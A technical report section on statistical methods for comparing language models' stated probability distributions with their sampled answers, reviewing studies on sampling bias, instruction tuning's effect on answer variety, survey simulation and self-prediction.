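With 26 equally likely letters and 20 runs, a perfect prediction appears to misplace almost half of the probability. *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under ℓ₁ Loss* (Han, Jiao and Weissman, 2014) shows that when the number of categories is fixed and the number of runs is large, no estimate from the same runs has a lower worst-case error than the observed frequencies. Reducing that error therefore requires more runs.

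The floor for the mean category error, by contrast, falls as the number of categories grows. With 20 runs, it is 0.09 for two equally likely categories and 0.03 for 26.

The floor also depends on how varied the answers are. With 20 runs and two categories, it is 0.088 for a 50/50 split, 0.033 for a 97/3 split, and zero if the model always gives the same answer. Comparing two models by their raw distances therefore favours the one with less varied answers. Categories the model never gives do not affect the floor for total variation distance.

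Free-form answers are harder because the list of possible answers may be endless. *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) notes that no fixed number of samples is enough for every such distribution. Han and colleagues find that even when entropy is limited, the worst-case error shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln n. Halving it requires squaring the number of runs, for example from 100 to 10,000. Using a short list of categories that includes "other" avoids this problem.

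### Choosing the number of runs

For the animals, sampling noise alone produces an average distance of about 0.50/√n, which is 0.05 for 100 runs. In many experiments, the distance will be larger than this average.

A researcher who wants a guarantee can use a bound from Canonne (2020), in *A short note on learning discrete distributions*. Let ε be the largest acceptable total variation distance between the observed frequencies and the output distribution, and δ the acceptable probability of exceeding it. It is then enough to have

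- n ≥ (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2ε²)

The proof uses the fact that the total variation distance is the largest gap between observed frequency and probability for any set of categories. There are 2^K such sets. For each one, the chance that its observed frequency exceeds its probability by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²), so the chance that this happens for at least one set is at most 2^K e^(−2nε²). Setting this product equal to δ and solving for n gives the bound.

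With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 1,016 runs for three categories and 4,204 for 26. These bounds are conservative because they hold for every distribution, including the hardest to estimate. Canonne also shows that the number of runs needed to limit the largest single error does not grow with the number of categories, so the largest error may be a more practical measure when there are many categories.

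### Correcting for the noise

It's tempting to subtract the noise floor from the measured distance, but this overcorrects when there is a real error. Suppose the second letter is "a" with a true probability of 70%, and we compare four predictions with 20 runs:

| Prediction for "a" | Real error | Average measured error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 0.080 |
| 75% | 0.05 | 0.089 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.115 |
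| 90% | 0.20 | 0.201 |

When the prediction is 90%, the observed frequency is almost always below it. Chance makes the gap larger in some experiments and smaller in others, but the average stays close to 0.20. Subtracting the floor of 0.080 would understate the gap as 0.121. *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* explains that a mean absolute deviation measures bias when the deviations all have the same sign, and random spread when they are centred on zero.

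The table also shows that 20 runs can barely distinguish a perfect prediction from one that is off by 5 points.

Squared error has a simple correction. If s is the stated probability, the average of (f − s)² is (q − s)² + q(1−q)/n, in which the second term is pure noise. We don't know q, but f(1−f)/(n−1) equals this term on average. The corrected squared error is therefore

- (f − s)² − f(1−f)/(n−1)

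Dividing by n − 1 instead of n makes up for the fact that f(1−f) is slightly too small on average.

Kambhatla and colleagues ran each survey question only five times. If an option has a true probability of 0.2, the standard error of its frequency over five runs is 0.18, almost as large as the probability itself. The table shows what happens if the prediction is exactly 0.2:

| Times the option came up | Probability | Squared error | Corrected |
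|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.8% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 41.0% | 0 | −0.04 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 5.1% | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.6% | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The uncorrected squared error averages 0.032, and the corrected one averages exactly zero. A single corrected result is still unreliable, so the correction is useful only when we average over many questions. That average must include the negative values, because replacing them with zeros would give the perfect prediction an average error of 0.020.

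With several categories, we correct each one and add up the results. If the prediction also comes from counts, we subtract the same term computed from the prediction's frequencies.

Meteorologists have long used a correction of this kind to score forecasts. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with the correction, the number of samples needed to measure a binned calibration error grows in proportion to the square root of the number of bins, rather than to the number of bins itself.

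Absolute error has no equally simple correction. *Minimax Estimation of the L₁ Distance* (Jiao, Han and Weissman, 2017) gives more complicated estimators for cases with very many categories. In the worst case, these perform about as well with n samples as the ordinary calculation does with n × ln n. By that rule, 1,000 runs would perform about as well as 6,900 with the ordinary calculation.

### A bias from sorting by observed frequency

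Binned MAD can also show disagreement when the predictions are perfect, if we sort the pairs by observed frequency. Suppose the true and predicted probabilities are 0.5 for every pair, and we observe each pair in 20 runs. Some frequencies come out above 0.5 by chance and others below. If we split the sorted pairs into two equal bins, the observed frequencies average about 0.41 in the lower bin and 0.59 in the upper one. The mean prediction is 0.50 in both, so the binned MAD is about 0.09.

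More prompts do not reduce this bias, because sorting puts the downward errors in one bin and the upward errors in the other. Only more runs per prompt reduce it, and with 200 runs each the score would still be 0.03.

The bias also distorts the calibration curve. The two points would be (0.41, 0.50) and (0.59, 0.50), making the model appear to overestimate its rarer answers and underestimate its more common ones. Binder and colleagues sorted their pairs by behaviour, so their scores probably include some of this bias.

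To avoid this, we can sort the pairs using half of the runs and score them using the other half. In the example, we would assign each pair to a bin based on its first ten runs and calculate the observed averages from the last ten. Chance in the first ten runs may put a pair in the upper bin, but it doesn't affect the last ten. The observed average is therefore close to 0.50 in both bins, and the score approaches zero as the number of prompts grows. We can then swap the halves, repeat the calculation and average the two scores. However, ten runs sort the pairs less accurately than 20, so each bin contains a wider mix of true probabilities and more real errors may cancel out.

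Kumar and colleagues also separated sorting from scoring in a test on ImageNet, where they set the bin boundaries with 5,000 images and measured the error on 25,000 others. They could split by image because they sorted the images by prediction. When we sort by behaviour, we have to split the runs of each prompt, using some to choose its bin and the others to measure the error. If we split the prompts instead, each prompt in the scoring set would still go into a bin according to its own noisy frequency.

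Some noise remains even without this bias. A formula in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* gives a perfect predictor a score of about u√(2B/(πM)), where M is the number of pairs, B is the number of equal-count bins, and u is the standard deviation of the noise in each observed frequency. With 20 runs and probabilities near 50%, u is 0.11. For 1,000 pairs sorted by prediction, a perfect predictor would then score about 0.009 with ten bins and 0.018 with 40.

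The same work suggests removing this dependence on the number of bins by calculating the score with several numbers of bins, plotting it against the square root of that number, and extending the line back to zero. For a perfectly calibrated predictor, the score at that point should be about zero. In one test, on 13,885 predictions of molecular energies, it was 1.9%, whereas earlier researchers had reported an error of about 5% with 15 bins. For self-predictions, this method may underestimate the error, because real errors also cancel more with fewer bins.

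### A simulation test

A simulation can estimate the noise for any measure, without a formula:

1. Keep the prompts and the stated distributions as they are.
2. For each prompt, have a computer draw answers from the stated distribution, as many as there were real runs.
3. Calculate the score from the simulated answers in exactly the same way as from the real ones, including any sorting and binning.
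4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 999 times.
5. Count how many simulated scores are at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by the number of simulations plus 1.

The result is a p-value. If it is small, sampling noise is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The simulated scores have the same binning bias as the real one, so the comparison is still fair.

In the earlier example, the model stated 80% "cat", 15% "bear" and 5% "bat", and the observed frequencies were 60%, 30% and 10%, a total variation distance of 0.20. If those frequencies came from only 20 runs, the evidence against the stated distribution would be only moderate, because a correct distribution would still produce a distance of 0.20 or more in about 5% of such experiments. If they came from 200 runs, chance alone would almost never produce a distance that large.

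Calibration researchers use similar tests for classifiers. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) proposes hypothesis tests to supplement the usual scores. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) describes a common approach called consistency resampling, which draws a new sample of cases as well as new outcomes.

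The choice of what to redraw affects the false-alarm rate. *T-Cal* (2022) points out that if the simulations come from the true distribution, rejecting whenever the real score is among the j highest gives a false-alarm rate of j/(N+1) for N simulations. With 19 simulations and j = 1, the rate is 5%, because if the prediction is right, the real score is one more draw and is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. The same argument applies to the five steps above, because they keep the prompts fixed and redraw only the answers. *T-Cal* gives no such guarantee for consistency resampling.

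If the prediction comes from counts of predicted answers, simulating from it would treat its random errors as part of the true distribution. The researcher can instead pool the observed and predicted answers for each prompt, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and measure the distance between the groups. Repeating this many times shows how large a distance chance produces when both sets come from the same distribution.

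A high p-value doesn't prove that the distributions agree, since a test with 20 runs would often miss an error of 10 points. But with enough runs, the test will detect errors too small to matter. For example, 100,000 runs will usually reveal the difference between a stated probability of 70% and a true probability of 70.6%. Researchers should therefore report the distance between the distributions along with the p-value.

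### Intervals over questions and comparing the model with itself

The simulation test assumes a fixed set of questions. Researchers use *bootstrapping* to estimate how much the average distance would change with other questions of the same kind. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes this as creating new datasets by sampling from the original one with replacement. With 200 questions, we draw 200 at random, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculate the average. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages form an approximate 95% interval.

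We should resample whole questions because the errors for different categories of one question are linked. To compare two models on the same questions, we calculate the difference between their scores in each resample.

A bootstrap interval does not remove the noise floor. If a model's predictions were perfect on 200 questions like the animal prompt, with 20 runs each, the interval would be roughly 0.10 to 0.12, which excludes zero even though the model made no errors. Meister and colleagues give a sampling error of 0.115 for their benchmark, so sampling noise alone could also produce a distance near that value.

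A *split-half comparison* estimates the floor by randomly dividing each prompt's runs into two halves and calculating the distance between them. With 40 runs of the animal prompt, the two halves of 20 differ by 0.16 on average. If a model's 20 counted predictions also differ from 20 runs by 0.16, the model predicts its answers about as well as one set of its answers predicts another.

A stated distribution has no sampling error of its own, so the floor for the full set of runs is half the split-half distance. With 20 runs, the two halves of ten differ by 0.22 on average, which gives the 0.11 calculated earlier. It also helps to compare the first half of the runs with the second, because if they differ by much more than random halves do, the provider may have changed the model or its settings during the experiment.

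### Measuring the distance between models that write long texts

Counting how often each answer appears doesn't work for long texts. If we collect two sets of 500 stories from the same model, probably no story will appear in both. The total variation distance between the two sets of observed frequencies is then 1, the maximum, although the true distance is zero.

*Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* uses token probabilities instead of counts. Its method generates texts with one model, then multiplies token probabilities to get each text's probability under both models. If the second model gives a text a lower probability than the first, the text's score is 1 minus the ratio of the second probability to the first. Otherwise, it is zero. The average score equals the total variation distance.

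To see why this works with the animals, suppose the first distribution gives "cat", "bear" and "bat" probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the second gives them 80%, 15% and 5%. "Cat" is more likely under the second, so it scores 0. "Bear" and "bat" are half as likely under the second as under the first, so each scores 0.5. The average, weighted by the first distribution, is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.20, the same as before.

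Every score is between 0 and 1, so the accuracy of the average depends on the number of texts sampled, not on the number of possible texts. A sample of 738 texts is enough to put the average within 0.05 of the true distance with 95% probability. The work still grows with text length, because the researcher has to look up a probability for each token.

Without access to token probabilities, one has to estimate them by repeatedly sampling the next token at every position. The best method for this in one study requires a number of queries that grows with the square of the text's length. In a test on an artificial example, sampling took about 600 times as many queries as reading the probabilities to reach a typical error of 0.05. Rare tokens are the main difficulty. In the study's real texts, the least likely token typically had a probability of about 0.0008, so it would take more than 1,000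 samples at that position, on average, to see it once.

One test used the token-probability method to compare vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models. Both ran the same small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with the same weights and sampling settings, and each generated 512 stories of 500 tokens. The total variation distance between their output distributions was 0.586, partly because small numerical differences add up over hundreds of tokens. Both programs also kept only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, and the two sets of tokens sometimes differed. Texts containing a token that one program had excluded accounted for about half of the distance.

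Keeping five tokens raised the distance to 0.86, and keeping 100 lowered it to 0.45. With 20 tokens, it ranged from 0.37 for a coding task to 0.59 for the story. So "the same model" on two services can have noticeably different output distributions over long texts. The difference may be much smaller for broad categories, such as whether the story ends happily, because merging categories cannot increase the total variation distance.

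Token probabilities are noisy too, because they shift slightly with the way a program batches requests. The estimated distance between a program and an identical copy is therefore above zero, but averaging repeated readings lowers this noise floor. The researchers used this to compare pairs of settings for one part of the calculation. For one pair, the distance kept falling in line with the noise floor, and the two settings turned out to run the same code. For another, it levelled off at a positive value, which indicated a real difference.

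Averaging does not remove a systematic error. Both programs have a function that calculates the probability of a finished text, but it follows different steps from generation. SGLang's function gave zero probability to 37% of the texts SGLang had just written. Using this function for both programs changed the estimated distance from 0.586 to 0.550, and repeated readings barely varied. The researchers therefore recommend recording the probabilities through the same process that generates the text.

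## Experiments comparing described distributions with sampled answers

When researchers ask a model to describe a distribution and also sample its answers, the description is usually more accurate than the samples. But most of these studies measure accuracy against an outside target, such as the odds of a coin or the results of an opinion poll, so they don't test whether the description matches the model's own answers.

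### Early results on coins and surveys

In 2024, Meister and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Opus, and obtained distributions from them in three ways. They read the token probabilities of the answer options, asked the model to write a sequence of 30 answers in one reply, and asked it to write out percentages.

The first experiment used a biased coin whose probability of heads was stated in the prompt. The written percentages and the share of heads in the 30-flip sequences were close to the stated probability, but the token probabilities for a single flip were often far from it.

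They then told the models to answer survey questions as a particular group, such as Democrats, would, and compared the results with the group's real answers. The table gives the average total variation distances.

| Model | Written percentages | Sequence of 30 answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
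| Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Written percentages were the most accurate for every model. Token probabilities did worse than giving every option the same probability, which gives a distance of 0.363, because they put nearly all the probability on one or two answers. Adjusting the temperature reduced the distance for GPT-4 from 0.550 to 0.273, so its token probabilities contained information about the less popular answers. For Llama 3 70B, the same adjustment reduced the distance only to 0.469.

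Even the best descriptions were not very accurate. For two of the three sets of questions, Meister and colleagues also asked people to guess how each group had answered. The people's guesses had an average distance of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's written percentages.

The distance was 9% larger for sequences than for written percentages with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 44% larger with Opus. Some of this is sampling noise, since 30 draws from a correct distribution would still be off by 0.115 on average. Token probabilities involve no sampling, so noise can't explain their poor results.

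### GPT-4o with a target in the prompt

Jang and colleagues compared described and sampled distributions in more detail in July 2026. They mainly tested GPT-4o at temperature 1, with 200 separate calls for each condition. GPT-4o could describe a 70/30 split between A and B but chose A in all 200 calls.

When the researchers swapped the two probabilities, GPT-4o chose B in all 200 calls. So the instruction changed which option the model chose, but the model still chose the same option every time. Another prompt asked for 1 and 5 equally often and never 2, 3 or 4. GPT-4o avoided the forbidden numbers but answered 1 every time.

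The main experiment compared sampling with two kinds of description on five tasks. For the first kind, GPT-4o wrote lists of 20 answers meant to match the target distribution. For the second, it wrote out the probabilities. The table shows total variation distances from the target.

| Target | One answer per call | Lists of 20 | Written probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5, equally likely | 0.743 | 0.000 | 0.045 |
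| Fair coin | 0.475 | 0.045 | 0.020 |
| 70%, 30% | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| 40%, 10%, 0%, 10%, 40% | 0.600 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| 50%, 20%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.035 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The sampling distances for the last three targets equal those a model would get by giving a most likely answer every time. For example, a model that always gives an answer that should come up 70% of the time misplaces the other 30% of the probability.

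The written probabilities may have been closer to the target than the measured distance of 0.03. Jang and colleagues had a computer draw 200 answers from each written distribution and measured how far those draws were from the target. With 200 draws, even an exactly correct description would have an average distance of about 0.04 over these five tasks, so the whole 0.03 could be sampling noise.

They also tried seven changes to the sampling prompt, including telling GPT-4o what it had answered in earlier runs, warning it about its bias, and showing it 20 answers in the right proportions. The average distance stayed between 0.43 and 0.52.

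### Token probabilities and random numbers

GPT-4o's token probabilities explain why sampling fails. On the 70/30 task, the natural logarithms of the probabilities of "A" and "B" differed by 14.75, so "A" was about 2.5 million times as likely as "B". A 70/30 split requires a difference of only 0.85. Without the instruction about probabilities, the difference was 6.5, so asking for a 30% share of "B" made "B" less likely.

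The gap was smaller for some targets, at 3.75 for a 50/30/20 split and 9.21 for the prompt that allowed only 1 and 5. Raising the temperature can't close a gap of 14.75 in practice. At 2, the highest temperature the interface allows, "A" would still be about 1,600 times as likely as "B". A 70/30 split would need a temperature of about 17.

One of the seven modified prompts told GPT-4o to choose a random number between 0 and 1 and then use it to pick an answer. For the 70/30 task, a number below 0.7 meant A and a higher one meant B. This would work if the number were random, but GPT-4o's numbers on this task were all between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A even though it applied the rule correctly in every call. On two of the five-option tasks, its final answer often didn't match the number it had chosen.

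GPT-4o's choices were also predictable when the prompt gave no target distribution. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls.

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, from April 2026, separates the ability to follow a sampling procedure from the ability to produce the randomness it requires. The researchers gave Alibaba's Qwen3 models a computer-generated random number between 0 and 1 and asked them to turn it into a digit from 0 to 9, with every digit equally likely. The digits from models with 4 billion or more parameters showed no statistically significant bias. Models with 8 billion or more could also convert the numbers into draws from a normal distribution. Without the supplied number, the Qwen3 models tested failed both tasks.

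In the same study, a prompt told Gemini 3.1 Pro to act as a security agent and inspect one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability so that an attacker could not predict the choice. In 1,024 separate calls, the model chose server C 70% of the time and server B 30%, and almost never chose the other two. An attacker who noticed this and attacked the least inspected server would succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% if the model chose evenly.

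The researchers tested sampling more thoroughly than description. They did not ask the models to write out a distribution in these tests, so their evidence that the models understood the target comes from the reasoning the models wrote before answering.

Letting the model run code doesn't always solve the problem. In one test, Gemini models wrote suitable code, but the results were not random, probably because the software environment started its random-number generator from the same point each time. Prompting the model to start the generator from the current time improved the results, although Gemini 2.5 didn't always do so.

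### Recognizing a biased coin

In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can recognize a distribution from data. They simulated 100 coin flips for each of 11 probabilities of heads, from 0% to 100%. They then showed each set to Llama 3.1 70B and asked whether the flips came from a coin with a particular probability of heads. The model was good at ruling out wrong probabilities.

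Xiao and colleagues repeated the test with flips that the model itself had produced, one per call. The model agreed much less often than before that the flips came from the coin it had been told to simulate, except when the requested probability was 0% or 100%. They count this as lower accuracy, but the flips were biased relative to the requested probability, so rejecting that probability was often reasonable.

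The wording of the sampling prompt made a large difference. Xiao and colleagues tested 101 probabilities, with 100 calls for each, and used the outcomes 1 and 0 instead of heads and tails. When the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, the average total variation distance was 0.25. It was 0.12 with the best wording, which gave the probabilities of both outcomes. The best wording differed between models, and asking for longer reasoning did not reliably help.

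Their remedy adapts a standard statistical method called rejection sampling. A computer flips a fair coin to get a 1 or a 0, and the model decides whether to accept the result. After each rejection, the computer flips again. If the target is 70% ones and 30% zeros, the model should accept every 1 and about 43% of the zeros. Out of 100 flips, the model would accept about 50 ones and 21 zeros, which is a 70/30 split.

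This method still requires the model to make a random decision about the zeros, but errors in that decision have less effect on the result. If the model accepted 60% of the zeros instead of 43%, an error of 17 percentage points, the final share of ones would be 62.5%, an error of 7.5 points. If the model rejected every zero, the result would be 100% ones, so the method can't correct for a model that always makes the same decision.

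The method reduced the average distance for Llama 3.1 70B from 0.20 to 0.06 over four wordings. With 100 answers per probability, sampling noise alone would produce a distance of about 0.03. The three other models tested also improved.

Some of the improvement came from the prompt. When Xiao and colleagues removed the outside randomness by always proposing a 1, the average distance was still only 0.12. The model often miscalculated the acceptance rate, but telling it how to calculate the rate properly made the full method slightly worse, raising its average distance to 0.07.

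### How instruction tuning reduces variety

A base model is a newly trained language model that only continues text. Developers then train it to follow requests, producing an instruction-tuned model. Jang and colleagues compared successive versions of OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, and found that this further training makes sampling worse.

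| Version of OLMo-2 | What the stage adds | Average distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | prediction of text | 0.236 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | imitation of example responses | 0.321 |
| Direct preference optimization | training to favour preferred responses over rejected ones | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning | rewards for answers that can be checked | 0.442 |

Each version builds on the one before, so the table doesn't show how much harm any stage would do by itself. Reinforcement learning added the least harm here, but it started from a model that already sampled badly.

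Three other pairs of models gave similar results. With instruction tuning, the average distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. Some individual tasks were exceptions, such as the 70/30 split, where Llama's distance fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

More training does not always reduce variety. Qwen2.5-Coder is the Qwen2.5 base model with a lot more training on non-instruction data, and its average distance was 0.17.

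One weakness of these comparisons is that the base models received three worked examples in the prompt, because they don't reliably follow bare instructions, whereas the instruction-tuned models received none. Jang and colleagues therefore ran another test with the same prompt throughout. They calculated how instruction tuning had changed each of the model's weights, then applied different proportions of that change. For Qwen2.5, the average distance was 0.20 with none of the change, 0.29 with half of it, 0.46 with all of it, and 0.52 with the change scaled up by 25%. The difference in prompts therefore can't be the whole explanation.

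*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* found the same pattern in token probabilities. When asked for a random digit, the base version of Qwen3 8B gave each of the ten digits a probability between 5% and 14%. The further-trained version put 97% of the probability on two digits.

Instruction tuning did not reduce Llama 3.1 8B's ability to describe a distribution. When Jang and colleagues asked for lists of 20 answers, the average distance from the target distribution was 0.08 for the base model and 0.06 for the instruction-tuned model.

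They suggest that training reduces variety because it usually rewards one answer at a time. If one answer earns the highest reward, the best strategy is to give it every time. They propose rewarding groups of answers instead, so that a model told to choose A 70% of the time would get the highest reward by doing so. They did not test this.

### Are lists samples or descriptions?

Meister and colleagues treat a list of answers in one reply as sampling, but Jang and colleagues treat it as description. A researcher could therefore report the same good list either as evidence that the model can sample or as evidence that it can only describe a distribution.

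The evidence from GPT-4o supports the second view. Jang and colleagues collected ten lists of 20 answers for each task, and the answers appeared in almost the same order in all ten. Independent draws would not produce such similar lists. Lists of coin flips also tended to alternate between heads and tails.

The length of the list also mattered. When GPT-4o wrote a list of one coin flip, the distance from a fair coin was 0.45, about as bad as ordinary sampling. With two flips per list, the distance was zero. A model can get this result without any randomness by writing one head and one tail each time.

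In *D-Models and E-Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) looked at the token probabilities behind such lists. They told eight models to write a long list of numbers containing 10% ones, 70% twos, 10% threes and 10% fours. In "deterministic" D-models, such as Qwen2.5 7B and DeepSeek V3, the most likely next number had a probability above 90% on average. In "exploratory" E-models, such as Mistral Small, the probabilities at each step were closer to the target percentages.

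Both kinds of model wrote lists with roughly the right proportions. A D-model can write a list in which about 70% of the numbers are 2 by putting almost all its probability on 2 at seven of every ten steps, and on some other number at the other three. The probability of a 2 then averages about 70% over the list, though it is not close to 70% at any single step.

Gu and colleagues first thought that these models might be correcting imbalances as they went, for example by making 2 more likely after too few twos. They found almost no correlation between past shortages and changes in the next probabilities. They suggest that the models instead follow an overall plan for the list, but they haven't shown how.

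Gu and colleagues classified GPT-4o as an E-model based on its lists. They also measured token probabilities on multiple-choice quiz questions, but they did not ask for a single draw from a target distribution. An E-model may therefore still give the same answer in every separate call, so the classification does not necessarily conflict with Jang and colleagues' tests, in which GPT-4o tended to give a single answer.

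Their distances also need converting before comparison with the other studies, because they use the measure called mean category error in this report. They report an average distance of 0.113 for D-models on the four-number task and 0.024 on a nearly even nine-number task, so the second result looks almost five times as accurate. Converted to total variation distances, these are about 0.23 and 0.11, which makes the second result about twice as accurate.

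### Newer models

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and is an old model by late 2026. Jang and colleagues repeated their five tasks on five newer models, with 200 separate calls per task. The averages below are calculated from their results for each task.

| Model | Average distance, separate calls | Distance on the 70/30 task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
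| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

All five models did better than GPT-4o on average, but none sampled reliably. The improvement between generations is uneven. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer, 73, in only 11% of calls, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls.

Lists of 20 remained accurate. The distance never exceeded 0.05 and was exactly zero in 22 of the 25 combinations of model and task. In this part of the study, Jang and colleagues did not ask for written probabilities.

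### Descriptions and samples of survey answers

Some social scientists use language models to simulate survey respondents. They describe a different person in each prompt, collect one answer per person, and treat the combined answers as an estimate of public opinion. Jang and colleagues tested this method with GPT-4o on 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They described 100 people by race, sex, age, education, income and party, and compared the model's combined answers with those of real respondents.

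The average distance from the Pew results was 0.46. It was 0.22 when the researchers instead asked GPT-4o once per question for the distribution of public opinion, without describing any people.

Each simulated person's answers varied little. The researchers repeated the same prompt 50 times for each of 100 combinations of person and question, and in 57 of them GPT-4o gave the same answer every time. Most of the variety in the combined answers must therefore have come from differences between the people described. Choosing people who matched the actual respondents to each question did not reduce the distance, which was then 0.48.

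Changing the prompt between calls helped more. When the researchers varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the personal description, the distance fell from 0.46 to 0.36. Random changes to spaces and punctuation had little effect. The 0.36 result is an average over several prompts, so it does not mean that the model samples better from any one of them.

### A model that did better when sampled

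*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well newer models predict human behaviour in economic games, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger, and on a personality questionnaire. It compared real people's answers with the models' sampled answers and with their written distributions, using Wasserstein distance, which takes into account how far apart the answers are. The table shows two of the nine tasks.

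| Model | Opening moves in games, sampled | Described | Questionnaire answers, sampled | Described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Centaur-70B | 16.9 | 32.3 | 0.43 | 0.78 |

The researchers converted the moves to a 0–100 scale, but the questionnaire uses a five-point scale, so distances are comparable only within a task.

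The three general-purpose models in the table did much better when they described the distribution than when their answers were sampled, both on these two tasks and on at least seven of the nine tasks overall. In the dictator game, where a player decides how to divide some money, all nine commercial models had the same sampling distance of 25.8, probably because they all chose the same division almost every time.

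Centaur-70B, a model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, gave the opposite result. It ranked second-best overall when sampled and worst when describing, and its sampled answers were closer to the human data than its described distributions on all nine tasks. Plausibly, a model trained to predict many individual choices learns to spread its token probabilities the way those choices are spread. The standard deviation of Centaur's sampled answers was 93% of the human figure, compared with 53% for Claude Opus 5.

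Huang and colleagues conclude that models trained on human behaviour tend to do better when sampled. The evidence is much stronger for Centaur than for the three other such models they tested both ways. Two of those did better on five tasks when sampled, and the third did better on only three.

They also trained two general-purpose models on about 650,000 examples of human behaviour and related research. This improved the models' sampled distributions by 46% and 63%, but their predictions of individual answers by only 4% to 12%. So poor sampling results at least partly from how developers train models, and further training can reduce it.

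Most of the nine tasks sample answers to different prompts instead of sampling one prompt repeatedly. In one task, for example, the model is given 49 of a person's 50 questionnaire answers and predicts the last. Each prompt is about a different person, so the variety in the answers comes partly from the prompts. On this task, the three general-purpose models in the table all did better when sampled than when asked about the whole population, perhaps because only the sampling prompts contained information about individuals.

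### Do these experiments compare a model with itself?

In tasks such as the 70/30 split, Jang and colleagues put the target in the prompt, so the model can describe it by copying. We therefore can't tell from the description whether the model will choose A in 70% of calls or in all of them.

Copying can't explain the survey results, because the prompt doesn't contain the poll's results. The models must have learned something about public opinion, or about these particular polls, during training. But the studies compare both the described distributions and the sampled answers with people's answers, not with each other.

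Two distributions can be equally far from a third and still differ from each other. Suppose 50% of people answer "yes". If a model describes a distribution with 70% "yes" and 30% of its sampled answers are "yes", both are off by 20 percentage points, but they are 40 points apart. If both were 70%, each would still be off by 20 points, but they would agree perfectly.

The published averages put bounds on the distance between the described and sampled distributions. The total variation distance between two distributions is at least the difference between their distances from a third, and at most the sum. For GPT-4o on the Pew questions, the average distance between the description and the sampled answers is therefore between 0.24 and 0.68, so the two disagree. The published scores aren't enough to calculate the exact distance.

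Jang and colleagues measured this distance for two small open models. It averaged 0.51 for Qwen3 8B and 0.56 for Qwen2.5 7B, and fell to 0.29 and 0.38 with varied prompts. But these distances don't show whether the models can predict their own answers, because the description was about the US public, while the sampled answers came from prompts about 100 imaginary people. A model could correctly state that real people disagree and also correctly predict that it would give the same answer for nearly every imaginary person.

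The games in BehaviorBench raise a similar problem. When sampled, the model chooses its own move, but the distribution it describes is of people's moves. A model that always divides the money equally can still correctly describe many people as dividing it unequally.

A direct comparison would ask the model about its own answers to the exact prompt used for sampling, at the same settings. For the 70/30 task, the question could be, "If you received this prompt 200 times in separate conversations, in what percentage of them would you answer A?" The correct answer for GPT-4o is 100%. An answer of 70% would be wrong by 30 percentage points, although Jang and colleagues would score it as a perfect description of the target. Self-prediction experiments ask questions like this.

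Jang and colleagues accept that describing a distribution is easier than sampling from it, but say this is the point of their comparison, because researchers who simulate surveys currently use the harder, less accurate method. This is a good reply if the goal is to estimate public opinion, since one call per question asking for a description gave less than half the error of 100 sampling calls. Descriptions were more accurate even on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, with an average distance of 0.34 compared with 0.49 for sampling.

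The advantage may not extend to groups that are poorly represented in the training data, and there is no way to check without real survey results. When a simulation needs a separate answer for each imaginary person, Meister and colleagues suggest asking the model for a written distribution and having a computer draw the answers from it. The simulated answers then follow the written distribution, but this doesn't change how the model itself answers.

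## Experiments in which models predict their own answer frequencies

In most experiments so far, models that haven't been trained to predict their own answers do so little or no better than a simple guess based on their average behaviour. Training a model on examples of its own behaviour improves its predictions, at least when the answers are short.

### Training models to predict themselves

In a 2024 experiment that later work builds on, Binder and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They recorded each model's answers to a large set of prompts at temperature 0, then trained the model further on about 30,000 questions about those answers. For example, one prompt is to name the next country after France, Japan and Portugal. If the model answers "Somalia", the training question is what the second character of its response would be, and the correct reply is "o".

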